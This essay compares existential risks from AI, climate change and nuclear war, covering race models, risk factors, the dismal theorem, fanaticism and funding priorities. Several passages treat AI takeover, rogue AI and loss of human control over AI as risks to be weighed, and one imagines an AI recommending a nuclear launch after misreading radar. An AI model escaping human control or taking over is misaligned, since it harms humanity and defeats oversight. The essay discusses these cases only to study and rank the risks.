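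AI is easier to study than the climate in one respect. Researchers can run the same AI model through a test thousands of times and change one detail at a time, whereas there is only one Earth, and many of its changes take centuries. But the results of these tests may not apply for long. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2050 the same way it does now, while the AI systems of 2050 may have little in common with the ones researchers are testing.

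## Are arms races risks in themselves or causes of other risks?

How dangerous future AI systems are will depend partly on how rushed their developers are. An arms race doesn't kill anyone by itself, but a world without one could be much safer, so arms races are hard to place on a list of dangers.

### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people can divide up total existential risk by what finally destroys humanity, such as an asteroid or an AI system. They can also ask how far the total would fall if some condition were removed, such as any chance of war between great powers. That fall is the size of the risk factor. Ord guesses that ruling out great-power war would cut this century's existential risk of 1 in 6 by about a tenth, a reduction of 1 in 60.

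Because a factor's effect on risk is measured in percentage points, it can be compared with an ordinary risk. Ord thinks people who worry about existential risk are too quick to admire work on asteroids and to overlook work on tensions between the United States and China. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid over a kilometre wide will hit the Earth this century. On these numbers, the threat of great-power war matters at least 2,000 times as much.

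Clare (2022), in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, describes three routes from great-power conflict to catastrophe. Tension can stop countries from cooperating against other dangers, a war can cause a catastrophe directly, and a war can combine with another danger to cause one.

To illustrate the measure, suppose that an arms race raises the risk from AI from 5% to 10% and the risk from nuclear war from 1% to 2%, and that the two risks are otherwise independent.

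| What the button removes | Total risk afterwards | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.8% | – |
| The race | 5.95% | 5.85 |
| All risk from AI | 2% | 9.8 |
| All risk from nuclear war | 10% | 1.8 |

The savings add up to 17.45 points, although there were only 11.8 points of risk to remove. Half of the AI risk exists only because of the race, so it appears under both headings in the table. The order also matters, because removing the race saves only one more point once the AI risk is gone.

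The table is still a fair guide to which button to press first. It misleads only readers who treat the savings as shares of a total. Calculating shares requires listing only the final causes, which excludes the arms race.

How much risk a factor adds also depends on what would replace it. "No race" could mean a treaty, one company far ahead of the rest, or nobody building advanced AI, and the last would remove the AI risk along with the race. A factor can also be too broad to be useful. "People don't take these dangers seriously enough" might account for most of the total risk, but knowing that doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Ord has a related worry that people will use the idea of risk factors to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. Better education, for example, probably lowers existential risk a little, but it already gets plenty of attention.

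### Why rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race between *n* teams to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

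A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

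*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*. The paper also has formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. They give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
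| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous. A higher µ makes them safer, because the result then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners. Surprisingly, the races become more dangerous when teams know how skilled they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak can win only by dropping its precautions, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to drop some of its own.

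These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows µ or *e* for the real AI industry. The model also assumes that safety precautions only hold a team back, whereas some make a product more useful. And each team in the model chooses only once, so it can't respond to what the others do.

### Races in which rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low. If it is high, all the stable patterns of the kind the paper mainly studies involve restraint, and at intermediate levels of risk either outcome is possible. Competition therefore doesn't always produce a race, but firms that underestimate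 the danger are likely to race.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build up a lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found nearly the opposite, because rivals in their model cannot respond to each other. AI companies release new systems often and watch one another closely, so the newer model seems the better guide to their behavior.

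*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the risk from three companies racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much computing power each company could use to make AI more capable, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. On Ord's measure, the race adds about 71 percentage points of risk.

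That figure is so large mainly because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75% is an assumption, and Gan also tries 25%. Delay helps in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. If researchers learned nothing useful during the extra months, going slowly would only prolong the danger.

Gan's explanation of why the companies race is more useful than the total. Each company wants the prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the prize first closes over 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1%, but the prize accounts for 65% of the gap when averaged over both orders of removal. The order matters because the two causes overlap, as the race and the AI risk did in the invented example.

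In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, though the audits could make the race safer.

### Is it worse to fall behind?

Governments, as well as companies, may race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would carry three risks: losing the race, starting a war, and losing control of the AI.

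An arms race raises the risk of war partly because automated weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. A government that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage might attack first, although the paper gives reasons to doubt this: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. A race also raises the risk of losing control of AI, because it takes time and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to work on safety together.

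A ranking that already has entries for nuclear war and AI takeover covers two of the three dangers of an arms race. The third, losing the race, could itself be an existential catastrophe if the winner set up a permanent dictatorship, so it belongs under an entry for permanent dictatorship.

The same fear of dictatorship is also the best reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should get well ahead, because it could then slow down at the critical moment and use its lead to work on safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When all competitors know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, so a bigger lead makes the AI safer.

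But the leader has to be willing to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. They add that China would have to let the United States pull ahead, and that an American monopoly could produce a dictator at home.

They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy of the early nuclear programmes, and most of the talk of a race comes from the American side. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since a government could race without announcing it, but it does suggest that an American sprint might start the race it was supposed to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, makes this one of its main objections.

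That paper describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that this stops being true once a disaster is bad enough. A simplified version of their game shows how. Two equally matched states value winning at 1 and losing at 0, and count an AI disaster as a loss of *C*. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. If both race, there is a 15% chance of disaster, which is the paper's figure. If only one races, suppose it wins nine times in ten, with a 15% chance of disaster when it does. The expected results for one state are:

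| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
| It races | 0.765 − 0.135*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival pauses, pausing is better when *C* is above about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better only when *C* is above about 22, because pausing alone cuts the chance of disaster only from 15% to 13.5%. Between 2 and 22, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and the result depends on what each side expects the other to do. The full model also allows for a leader that pauses while a weaker rival races to catch up.

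*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that the shared catastrophe does not affect the rivals' decisions. That is nearly right in the second column, where disaster is almost equally likely whatever the state does, but wrong in the first, where a pause removes the danger. The case for racing is therefore strongest when nobody can check whether a rival has stopped, and inspections would weaken it.

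### Nuclear weapons after New START

The older arms race is in nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides were not talking.

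Since then relations have improved a little. In November Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that more talks will follow. A three-way treaty still looks distant. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists China's smaller arsenal among Beijing's reasons for resisting one.

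The world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads in 2023, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s, and the United States and Russia owned nearly nine in ten of them. The end of a treaty doesn't by itself add warheads. A new build-up would matter partly because each side might misjudge the other's plans, and partly because a war with more warheads could burn more cities.

### The dispute over nuclear winter

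A nuclear war could kill people far from any explosion, mainly by causing a nuclear winter. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and dims the sun for years, so harvests fail. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that nobody had thought of this until 1982 or 1983, nearly forty years after the first bombs.

Scientists still disagree about how bad a nuclear winter would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that Xia and colleagues estimate more than 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion from one between India and Pakistan. Reisner and colleagues expect fires to produce less soot and spread it less widely, with milder effects. The death tolls depend on the soot because it causes nearly all the later effects, including the cold and the famine.

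The dispute affects which nuclear wars would count as global catastrophes. Two billion deaths is a quarter of humanity, and forecasters usually set the threshold at 10%. If Xia and colleagues are right, even a regional war would count, so there are more ways for a nuclear catastrophe to start. If wars would produce much less soot than they estimate, perhaps only a war between the largest powers would count.

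Even 5 billion deaths from a nuclear war would leave about 3 billion people alive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think such a war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They worry more that the survivors would be less able to deal with other threats, which makes nuclear war a risk factor as well as a risk.

*A Critique of The Precipice* describes a hypothetical argument between someone who ranks AI first because it is the most likely cause of catastrophe and someone who ranks nuclear war first partly because it increases the other risks. The paper objects that Ord's book offers no clear way to settle the disagreement. Ord's button does offer one in principle, because it counts direct and indirect effects together.

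Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%. If living through one added five percentage points to the risk of a later existential catastrophe, the indirect risk would be 0.2%, twice Ord's entire estimate for nuclear war. It would have to be about fifty times larger to exceed the 10% estimate for AI. The five points are a guess, and a nuclear war might even lower the later risk if it destroyed the world's chip factories and delayed dangerous AI.

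### Disasters that set each other off

Researchers who study systemic risk think these indirect effects deserve far more attention. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue, in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's summary, that early work on global catastrophes concentrated on hazards, such as a war or a virus, and neglected what makes people vulnerable to them and what amplifies the damage. The astronomer Martin Rees gives supply chains as an example. A disaster that cut off power and food deliveries would soon make cities uninhabitable, even if it did them little direct damage.

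A list of hazards hides such connections. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) calls the risks it covers interconnected, but it discusses weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decision-making in separate articles. An AI system that misread a radar signal and recommended a nuclear launch would belong in both.

Ord is sceptical of stories in which two disasters strike together. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Even a strong link may add little. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and that it would make an existential natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts the normal risk of such a pandemic at 1 in 10,000 a century, so the link adds only about 1 in 22,000 to that risk.

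Systemic-risk researchers can fairly reply that disasters are often not independent, and that a shared cause can raise risk more than disasters coinciding by chance. Ord partly agrees. If ordinary climate change strained governments enough to raise AI risk by a tenth, it would add nearly a percentage point of risk, about 200 times as much as the pandemic link. The connections most likely to change a ranking are therefore those between common strains, such as rivalry between governments, and the largest risks. Ord knows of no good estimate of how strong these connections are, and invites others to produce one.

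## How should a danger that cannot be modelled be weighed?

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that, other things being equal, the more speculative the probability of an extreme disaster is, the more important it is to take that disaster into account. A nearly opposite option is to wait for better estimates and, until then, leave out any danger whose probability nobody can calculate.

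### The dismal theorem

Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". His example is climate change, but the mathematics would apply to any danger with no known limit to the damage.

An extra unit of consumption matters more to poor people than to rich ones. In the model, today's consumption is 1, and C is consumption about two hundred years from now, after climate damage. An extra unit is then worth C^(−η), where η measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, a common estimate, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much to a society living on a tenth of today's consumption as it is today.

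The amount people should give up now to guarantee that future society one more unit of consumption depends on the average of C^(−η) over all possible outcomes. If y is the fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale, so that C = e^(−y), an extra unit is worth e^(ηy), which grows exponentially with the size of the disaster.

If y follows a bell curve of known width, the average is finite, because the curve's tail shrinks faster than e^(ηy) grows. But people have to estimate the width from limited evidence, so they can never quite rule out a very wide curve. Averaging over all possible widths gives a curve with a fat tail, in which the probability of a fall of size y shrinks only as 1/y^(n+k). Here n is the amount of evidence and k represents what people knew beforehand.

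With η = 2, a fall of size y therefore adds roughly e^(2y)/y^(n+k) to the average. If n + k is 10, this amount is about 0.05 at y = 10 and 23,000 at y = 20, and it keeps growing as y rises. More evidence delays the growth but doesn't stop it, so the average has no finite limit.

At y = 10, however, people would consume 1/22,000 of what they do today, which is too little to survive on. Weitzman therefore sets a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. The minimum depends on λ, a measure of how much a society would pay to avoid its own end. For one person, λ is around 100, meaning they would give up about 1% of their consumption to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. For a whole civilisation it is presumably much higher. The theorem is that as λ rises without limit, so does the average.

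With any particular λ, the answer is finite. If η is 2 and the catastrophe has probability q, Weitzman's equations imply that the share of consumption worth giving up to prevent it is:

w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

For a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, that is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 (Weitzman's own example) and 98% if λ is 10,000. Nobody has a good way to choose among these values of λ, so removing the infinity leaves most of the problem unsolved.

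### Nordhaus's reply

Another climate economist, Nordhaus (2010), replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that a fat tail produces the infinity only if it is very fat or people are very averse to risk. In a simplified version of the model, where k measures how quickly the probability shrinks as consumption approaches zero, the average is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least 1 + k.

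Nordhaus estimated k from large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and in a separate set of 24 richer countries. His estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. With k = 3, η would have to be at least 4, twice the usual estimate. This is good evidence about wars and slumps, but a country in a slump can still trade with countries that are doing better. That would be impossible if the whole world economy collapsed.

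The theorem also requires the loss to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Under this assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so it seems more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

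Nordhaus also points out that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, their infinite expected cost would not change what anyone should do.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, answers this last objection by adding a policy to the model. Suppose the probability of warming by T degrees shrinks as 1/T^g, and consumption shrinks as 1/T^γ. The expected loss is finite only if:

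g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Nordhaus's own climate model uses γ = 2, and the long tail of the warming distribution gives g = 2. The loss is then infinite if η is 1.5 or more, and the usual estimate of η is 2. Cutting emissions may not thin the tail enough to help.

Millner does accept the objection about how bad the worst outcome can be. If there is a limit, the expected loss is finite, but deciding where the limit lies is partly an ethical question. Asking the public may not settle it. Millner shows that even if everyone thinks there is a limit, the combined total for society may still be unlimited, because a tiny number of extremely cautious people can dominate it.

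### Two infinite losses

A more serious problem is that the theorem can make differences in probability irrelevant to ranking. Ord puts existential risk from AI at 10% and from climate change at 0.1%, but if both catastrophes have an infinite expected loss, neither ranks higher, even though the one from AI is a hundred times as likely.

Weitzman listed nuclear proliferation, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that rival climate change. The paper ranks climate change above two other dangers, asteroids and genetically modified crops, because people know more about those. Astronomers have records of orbits and past collisions. Countless mutations have already occurred during evolution, so an escaped crop gene is unlikely to take over in the wild. There is no comparable evidence to limit estimates of how bad climate change could be.

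Weitzman did not apply this test to computers. Today it would probably rank AI above climate change, because there is less evidence about AI and less agreed theory. But ranking dangers by how little we know about them has an absurd result, since a danger that somebody had just made up would rank highest.

A finite λ allows a ranking again. If an AI takeover and extreme warming would both end civilisation, λ is the same for both, and the formula for w ranks them by probability. But the theorem was supposed to make those probabilities unnecessary. The amounts are also impossible to pay. With λ = 1,000 and Ord's probabilities, society should give up 99% of its consumption to prevent the AI catastrophe and 50% to prevent the climate one. Even tiny risks can call for large sacrifices. When Growiec and Prettner capped a growing extinction risk from AI at 0.000001, the planner in their model would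 still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, explain why such figures should not be added together. In one example, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. Society should be willing to pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both, because paying to prevent one leaves it poorer. If preventing each costs 35%, each looks worth preventing by itself, but the best choice is to prevent only one. Starting with the worst danger can also be a mistake. In another example, with three catastrophes, the best plan is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest.

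### Other rules for the same choice

Several other rules don't need a single probability. To compare them, imagine a government that can afford only one of two programmes. One would remove a tenth of the existential risk from AI, and the other a tenth of the existential risk from climate change. The risk from AI is either 0.1%, close to the sceptics' figure, or 10%, Ord's figure. The risk from climate change is either 0.01% or 1%, a tenth of Ord's figure or ten times it. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each choice removes.

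| If the true risks are | AI programme | Climate programme | Money split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 0.1%, climate 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0055 |
| AI 0.1%, climate 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
| AI 10%, climate 0.01% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| AI 10%, climate 1% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The **precautionary principle**, in its usual form, is that a lack of scientific proof is no excuse for failing to act against a serious threat. It is a good answer to somebody who wants to wait for proof of an AI takeover, because the proof might arrive too late. But both dangers are serious and unproven, so the principle supports both programmes and doesn't help the government choose. Precautions can also be dangerous. Weitzman, who describes the dismal theorem as a kind of precautionary principle, asks how to compare the worst outcomes of climate change with those of nuclear power or of artificially cooling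 the planet.

**Avoiding the worst case.** A government could choose the programme whose worst possible result is least bad. Humanity might die out under either programme, so their worst outcomes are equally bad. The government could instead compare the total risk in the last row of the table, which is the worst case. There, the AI programme leaves a 10% risk (9% from AI and 1% from climate) and the climate programme leaves 10.9%, so the AI programme ranks first. But if the AI programme might backfire and raise AI risk by a tenth, perhaps by speeding up a race, its worst case becomes 12% and the climate programme ranks first. This is true even if the chance of backfiring is one in a million, because the rule doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is.

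**Ranges of probability.** The government could accept that it has only a range of probabilities for each danger, and prefer a programme only if it does better across the whole range. The AI programme does better in three rows but worse in the second, so this method gives no ranking. It can still rank dangers whose ranges don't overlap. For example, the whole AI range is above the ceiling for natural extinction risks. But the government still has to spend the money, so it needs another rule for undecided cases.

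**Doing well across many models.** A robust choice does reasonably well whichever model turns out to be right. One way to find it is to compare regret, the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. The AI programme has the smallest maximum regret, at 0.09 points, compared with about 0.5 for splitting the money and about 1 for the climate programme. If the government compares proportions instead, splitting the money is best, because it always achieves at least half of what the best choice would, whereas the AI programme achieves only a tenth in the second row. Both are reasonable meanings of "robust". For dangers to human survival, regret in percentage points seems the better measure, because a point of risk matters equally whichever row it comes from.

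If all four rows are equally likely, the AI programme removes 0.505 points on average. A government that knew which row was true could remove an average of 0.5275, by switching programmes only in the second row. It should therefore spend at most about 4% of its budget on finding out which row is true before it chooses. This research is most valuable when the ranking is close. If the higher figure for AI were 1% instead of 10%, the two programmes would be nearly equal on average, and the research would be worth up to 29% of the budget.

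These figures hold only if research can find the answer in time. Weitzman notes that climate catastrophes develop slowly enough to allow some learning and changes of course, but greenhouse gases keep affecting the climate for centuries, so some of what is learned may come too late to help. If Christiano is right about AI, there may be only a few years to learn anything, and better information could fail to arrive in time for those who wait for it.

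### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Going back to expected loss means giving weight again to dangers that somebody has simply invented. If there is no limit to how large a loss can be, anyone can offset a tiny probability by imagining a bigger catastrophe. This problem is called *Pascal's mugging*, and *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) describes it as a flood of minuscule-probability hypotheses that threatens rational decision-making.

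Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning to its conclusion "fanaticism". Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines a negative version, which concerns losses. It holds that for any certain loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger loss so bad that it is better to accept the certain loss than to face that probability of the larger one.

A mild form of this is common sense. Russell describes a woman who misses her mother's birthday because her cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. She is probably giving up something important for nothing, but most people would think she was right. It is much harder to accept such a sacrifice when the chance of harm is one in a trillion trillion.

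Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss should outweigh a certain but smaller one. In its main example, which involves a gain, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Even if that chance is 1 in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value. Most people find it absurd to choose the research, but Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict someone on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

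A better argument is that it is hard to say where to stop trading probability for higher stakes. Suppose you are certain to save a million lives, and someone offers you instead a 99% chance of saving a thousand times as many. That seems a good trade. Now suppose they keep making the same offer, each time multiplying the lives by a thousand and the chance of success by 0.99. After 1,000 trades the chance is about 1 in 23,000, and after 10,000 it is about 2 in 10^44. Anyone who dislikes the final gamble has to refuse one of the trades, or accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory faces a choice of this kind, and they find all the options unpalatable.

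In *In Defence of Moderation*, Barrett (2024) thinks accepting the final gamble is the worst option. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is impossible, so a fanatic would have to spend their life chasing tiny chances of it. Barrett rejects solving this by limiting how much value counts, because in a world already near the limit, even a very likely and enormous improvement would count for almost nothing. Barrett prefers ignoring tiny probabilities, particularly tiny probabilities that your own action makes a huge difference.

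That rule has an awkward result for existential risk, however. Suppose people ignore any chance below 1 in a million. They would then give no weight to a donation that cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million, as in Bostrom's example. But a thousand such donations would together cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is large enough to count. So each donor would have a reason to keep their money, although all would agree that the donations were worth making together.

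Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true. Some general principles behind the arguments for it actually contradict it, while narrower versions of them support it.

The dispute over fanaticism matters less for comparing AI with climate change than it might seem. Even a probability of 0.1% is far above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. Someone can reject fanaticism completely and still worry about both dangers, at least when deciding what a whole government should do.

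### Giving weak arguments less weight

A more practical way to deal with far-fetched dangers is to ask how reliable the argument for each one is. Someone who reads an argument that a risk is 10% doesn't have to adopt that figure. They can combine it with their earlier estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable.

Probabilities this small are easier to handle as powers of ten. Suppose you start out thinking that a risk is about 1 in 10,000, or 10^(−4), and that you could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. On the logarithmic scale, your starting estimate is −4 with a standard deviation of 1. You then hear an argument that the risk is 10%, or −1 on the same scale. If the argument has a typical error of e, and the errors follow bell curves, your new median is:

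(−4 + (−1)/e²)/(1 + 1/e²)

If e is 1, the argument is as reliable as your starting estimate, so the new median is halfway between the two, at −2.5, or about 0.3%. If e is 0.5, the argument gets four times the weight of your starting estimate, and the new median is −1.6, or about 2.5%.

The average is higher than the median because a risk that turns out to be ten times higher than expected raises the average much more than one that turns out to be ten times lower reduces it. The remaining uncertainty has a variance V = 1/(1 + 1/e²), and the average is about e^(2.65V) times the median, where the e in this second formula is the constant 2.718.

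| Typical error of the argument | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.3% |

So a weak argument should move people much less than its conclusion suggests, but they shouldn't ignore it. Even with a typical error of 2, which means the argument could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, it raises the average risk from 0.14% to about 0.3%.

Suppose the argument for 10% is about AI, and a more reliable argument, with a typical error of 0.5, puts climate risk at 0.1%. At face value, AI is 100 times as risky as climate change. Starting from the same −4, climate risk has a median of 0.06% and an average of 0.11%. AI is then about 11 times as risky on average if its argument has an error of 1, but only about three times as risky if the error is 2, in which case climate change has the higher median.

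Expected loss uses the average risk, so AI still ranks first in that last case. But about 70% of AI's average comes from a 6% chance that the true risk is above 1%, so the ranking depends on the shape of the tail, the part of the curve people know least about.

The starting estimate matters too. After hearing the argument with an error of 1, someone who began at 1 in 1,000 would end up with an average AI risk of 3.8%, three times as high as someone who began at 1 in 10,000. The estimate also has to date from before they heard the argument. Many people who think about AI risk have known the main arguments for years, and if those arguments already shaped their starting estimate, this method would count them twice.

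## Which risk should receive the next unit of effort?

Where the next million dollars should go depends on how much risk the money would remove, so even a perfectly reliable estimate of every risk would not be enough to decide. For example, nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, so spending a billion dollars on prevention would achieve nothing, however likely an eruption was.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

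The best-known method splits the value of an extra dollar into three factors. The careers charity behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* developed its version from one by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Importance is the good that people would do by solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem they would solve by doubling their effort. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem gets already. The three multiply together:

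good done / extra dollar = (good done / share solved) × (share solved / proportional rise in effort) × (proportional rise in effort / extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the marginal value. The last factor is 1 divided by current spending, so an extra $1 million raises spending on a problem by 10% if it gets $10 million a year, but by only 0.01% if it gets $10 billion.

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, vaccinating more children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars, while the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. 80,000 Hours assumes that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of effort solves about the same further share of the problem. But returns may rise at first in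 a field with fewer than a hundred people. And for a one-off solution, such as a new vaccine, neglectedness depends on all the research money ever spent, not this year's budget.

With logarithmic returns, there can be cases where a larger risk should get less new money than a smaller one. Suppose a 10% risk gets $10 billion a year, a 2% risk gets $1 billion, and doubling the money would remove a tenth of either. Doubling removes 1 percentage point of the larger risk, or 0.1 points per billion dollars, and 0.2 points of the smaller risk for $1 billion. The smaller risk should get the next billion. After that, doubling its funding again would cost $2 billion, and the two risks would be equally good places to spend.

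### Climate finance and AI safety funding

Climate change receives far more money than AI safety. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) reported that global climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024 and estimated $2.1 trillion for 2025. There is no comparable total for AI safety, but *AI safety funder bulletin*, a forum post, collects figures for several donors. Judging by these figures, Longview, which advises large donors, will direct about $350 million in 2026, while Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million. Allowing for other funders, $1 billion a year is a reasonable round estimate for donations, excluding spending by AI companies and governments.

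The table combines these sums with Ord's probabilities, again on the assumption that doubling the money would remove a tenth of each risk. The last column replaces total climate finance with an invented $1 billion for work aimed specifically at extreme warming.

| | AI | Climate, all finance | Climate, extreme warming only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Risk removed by doubling the money | 1 point | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
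| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $2.1 trillion | $1 billion |
| Risk removed per extra $1 billion | 1 point | 0.000005 points | 0.01 points |

AI safety is about 210,000 times better value than the climate work in the second column, but only 100 times better than the work in the third, so the choice of which climate spending to count changes the answer by a factor of 2,100. Replacing Ord's 10% with the AI sceptics' 0.12% changes the answer far less, although it almost eliminates AI safety's lead over the third column.

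Either column can be the right one to use, depending on the decision. A wind farm makes extreme warming slightly less likely by lowering emissions, so a funder considering another one should compare it with everything else that does the same. A funder considering research on cloud decks should look at how little of the $2.1 trillion goes to such research.

The forum post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, and BOTECs are back-of-the-envelope calculations) describes this flaw as mismatched boundaries. People often use a broad definition of a problem to judge its importance and a narrow one to judge its neglectedness, which inflates the result. The AI column is open to the same criticism because it compares the whole risk from AI with donations alone.

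A broad definition of a problem can also hide how little anyone can do about it. In the post's example, doctors plan to vaccinate 100 people. Somebody then expands the problem to include 100,000 people in a war zone whom the doctors can hardly reach. The problem's importance rises about a thousandfold, and it is still neglected. Many people who use the method assume that tractability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100, so they lower their estimate of it by that much at most. The project now looks at least ten times better, although the money would go to the same 100 people.

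"Preventing AI takeover" could easily be a problem of this kind, since it may include takeovers that no current research could prevent. The post's author doubts that any amount of technical research could bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero. The author thinks the method works best for narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes. For AI and climate change, it seems better to estimate directly what a particular project would achieve and use the three factors as a rough check.

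### When one catastrophe makes another irrelevant

The value of removing one existential risk also depends on the others, because humanity can only be destroyed once. If the risks are independent, the total is:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

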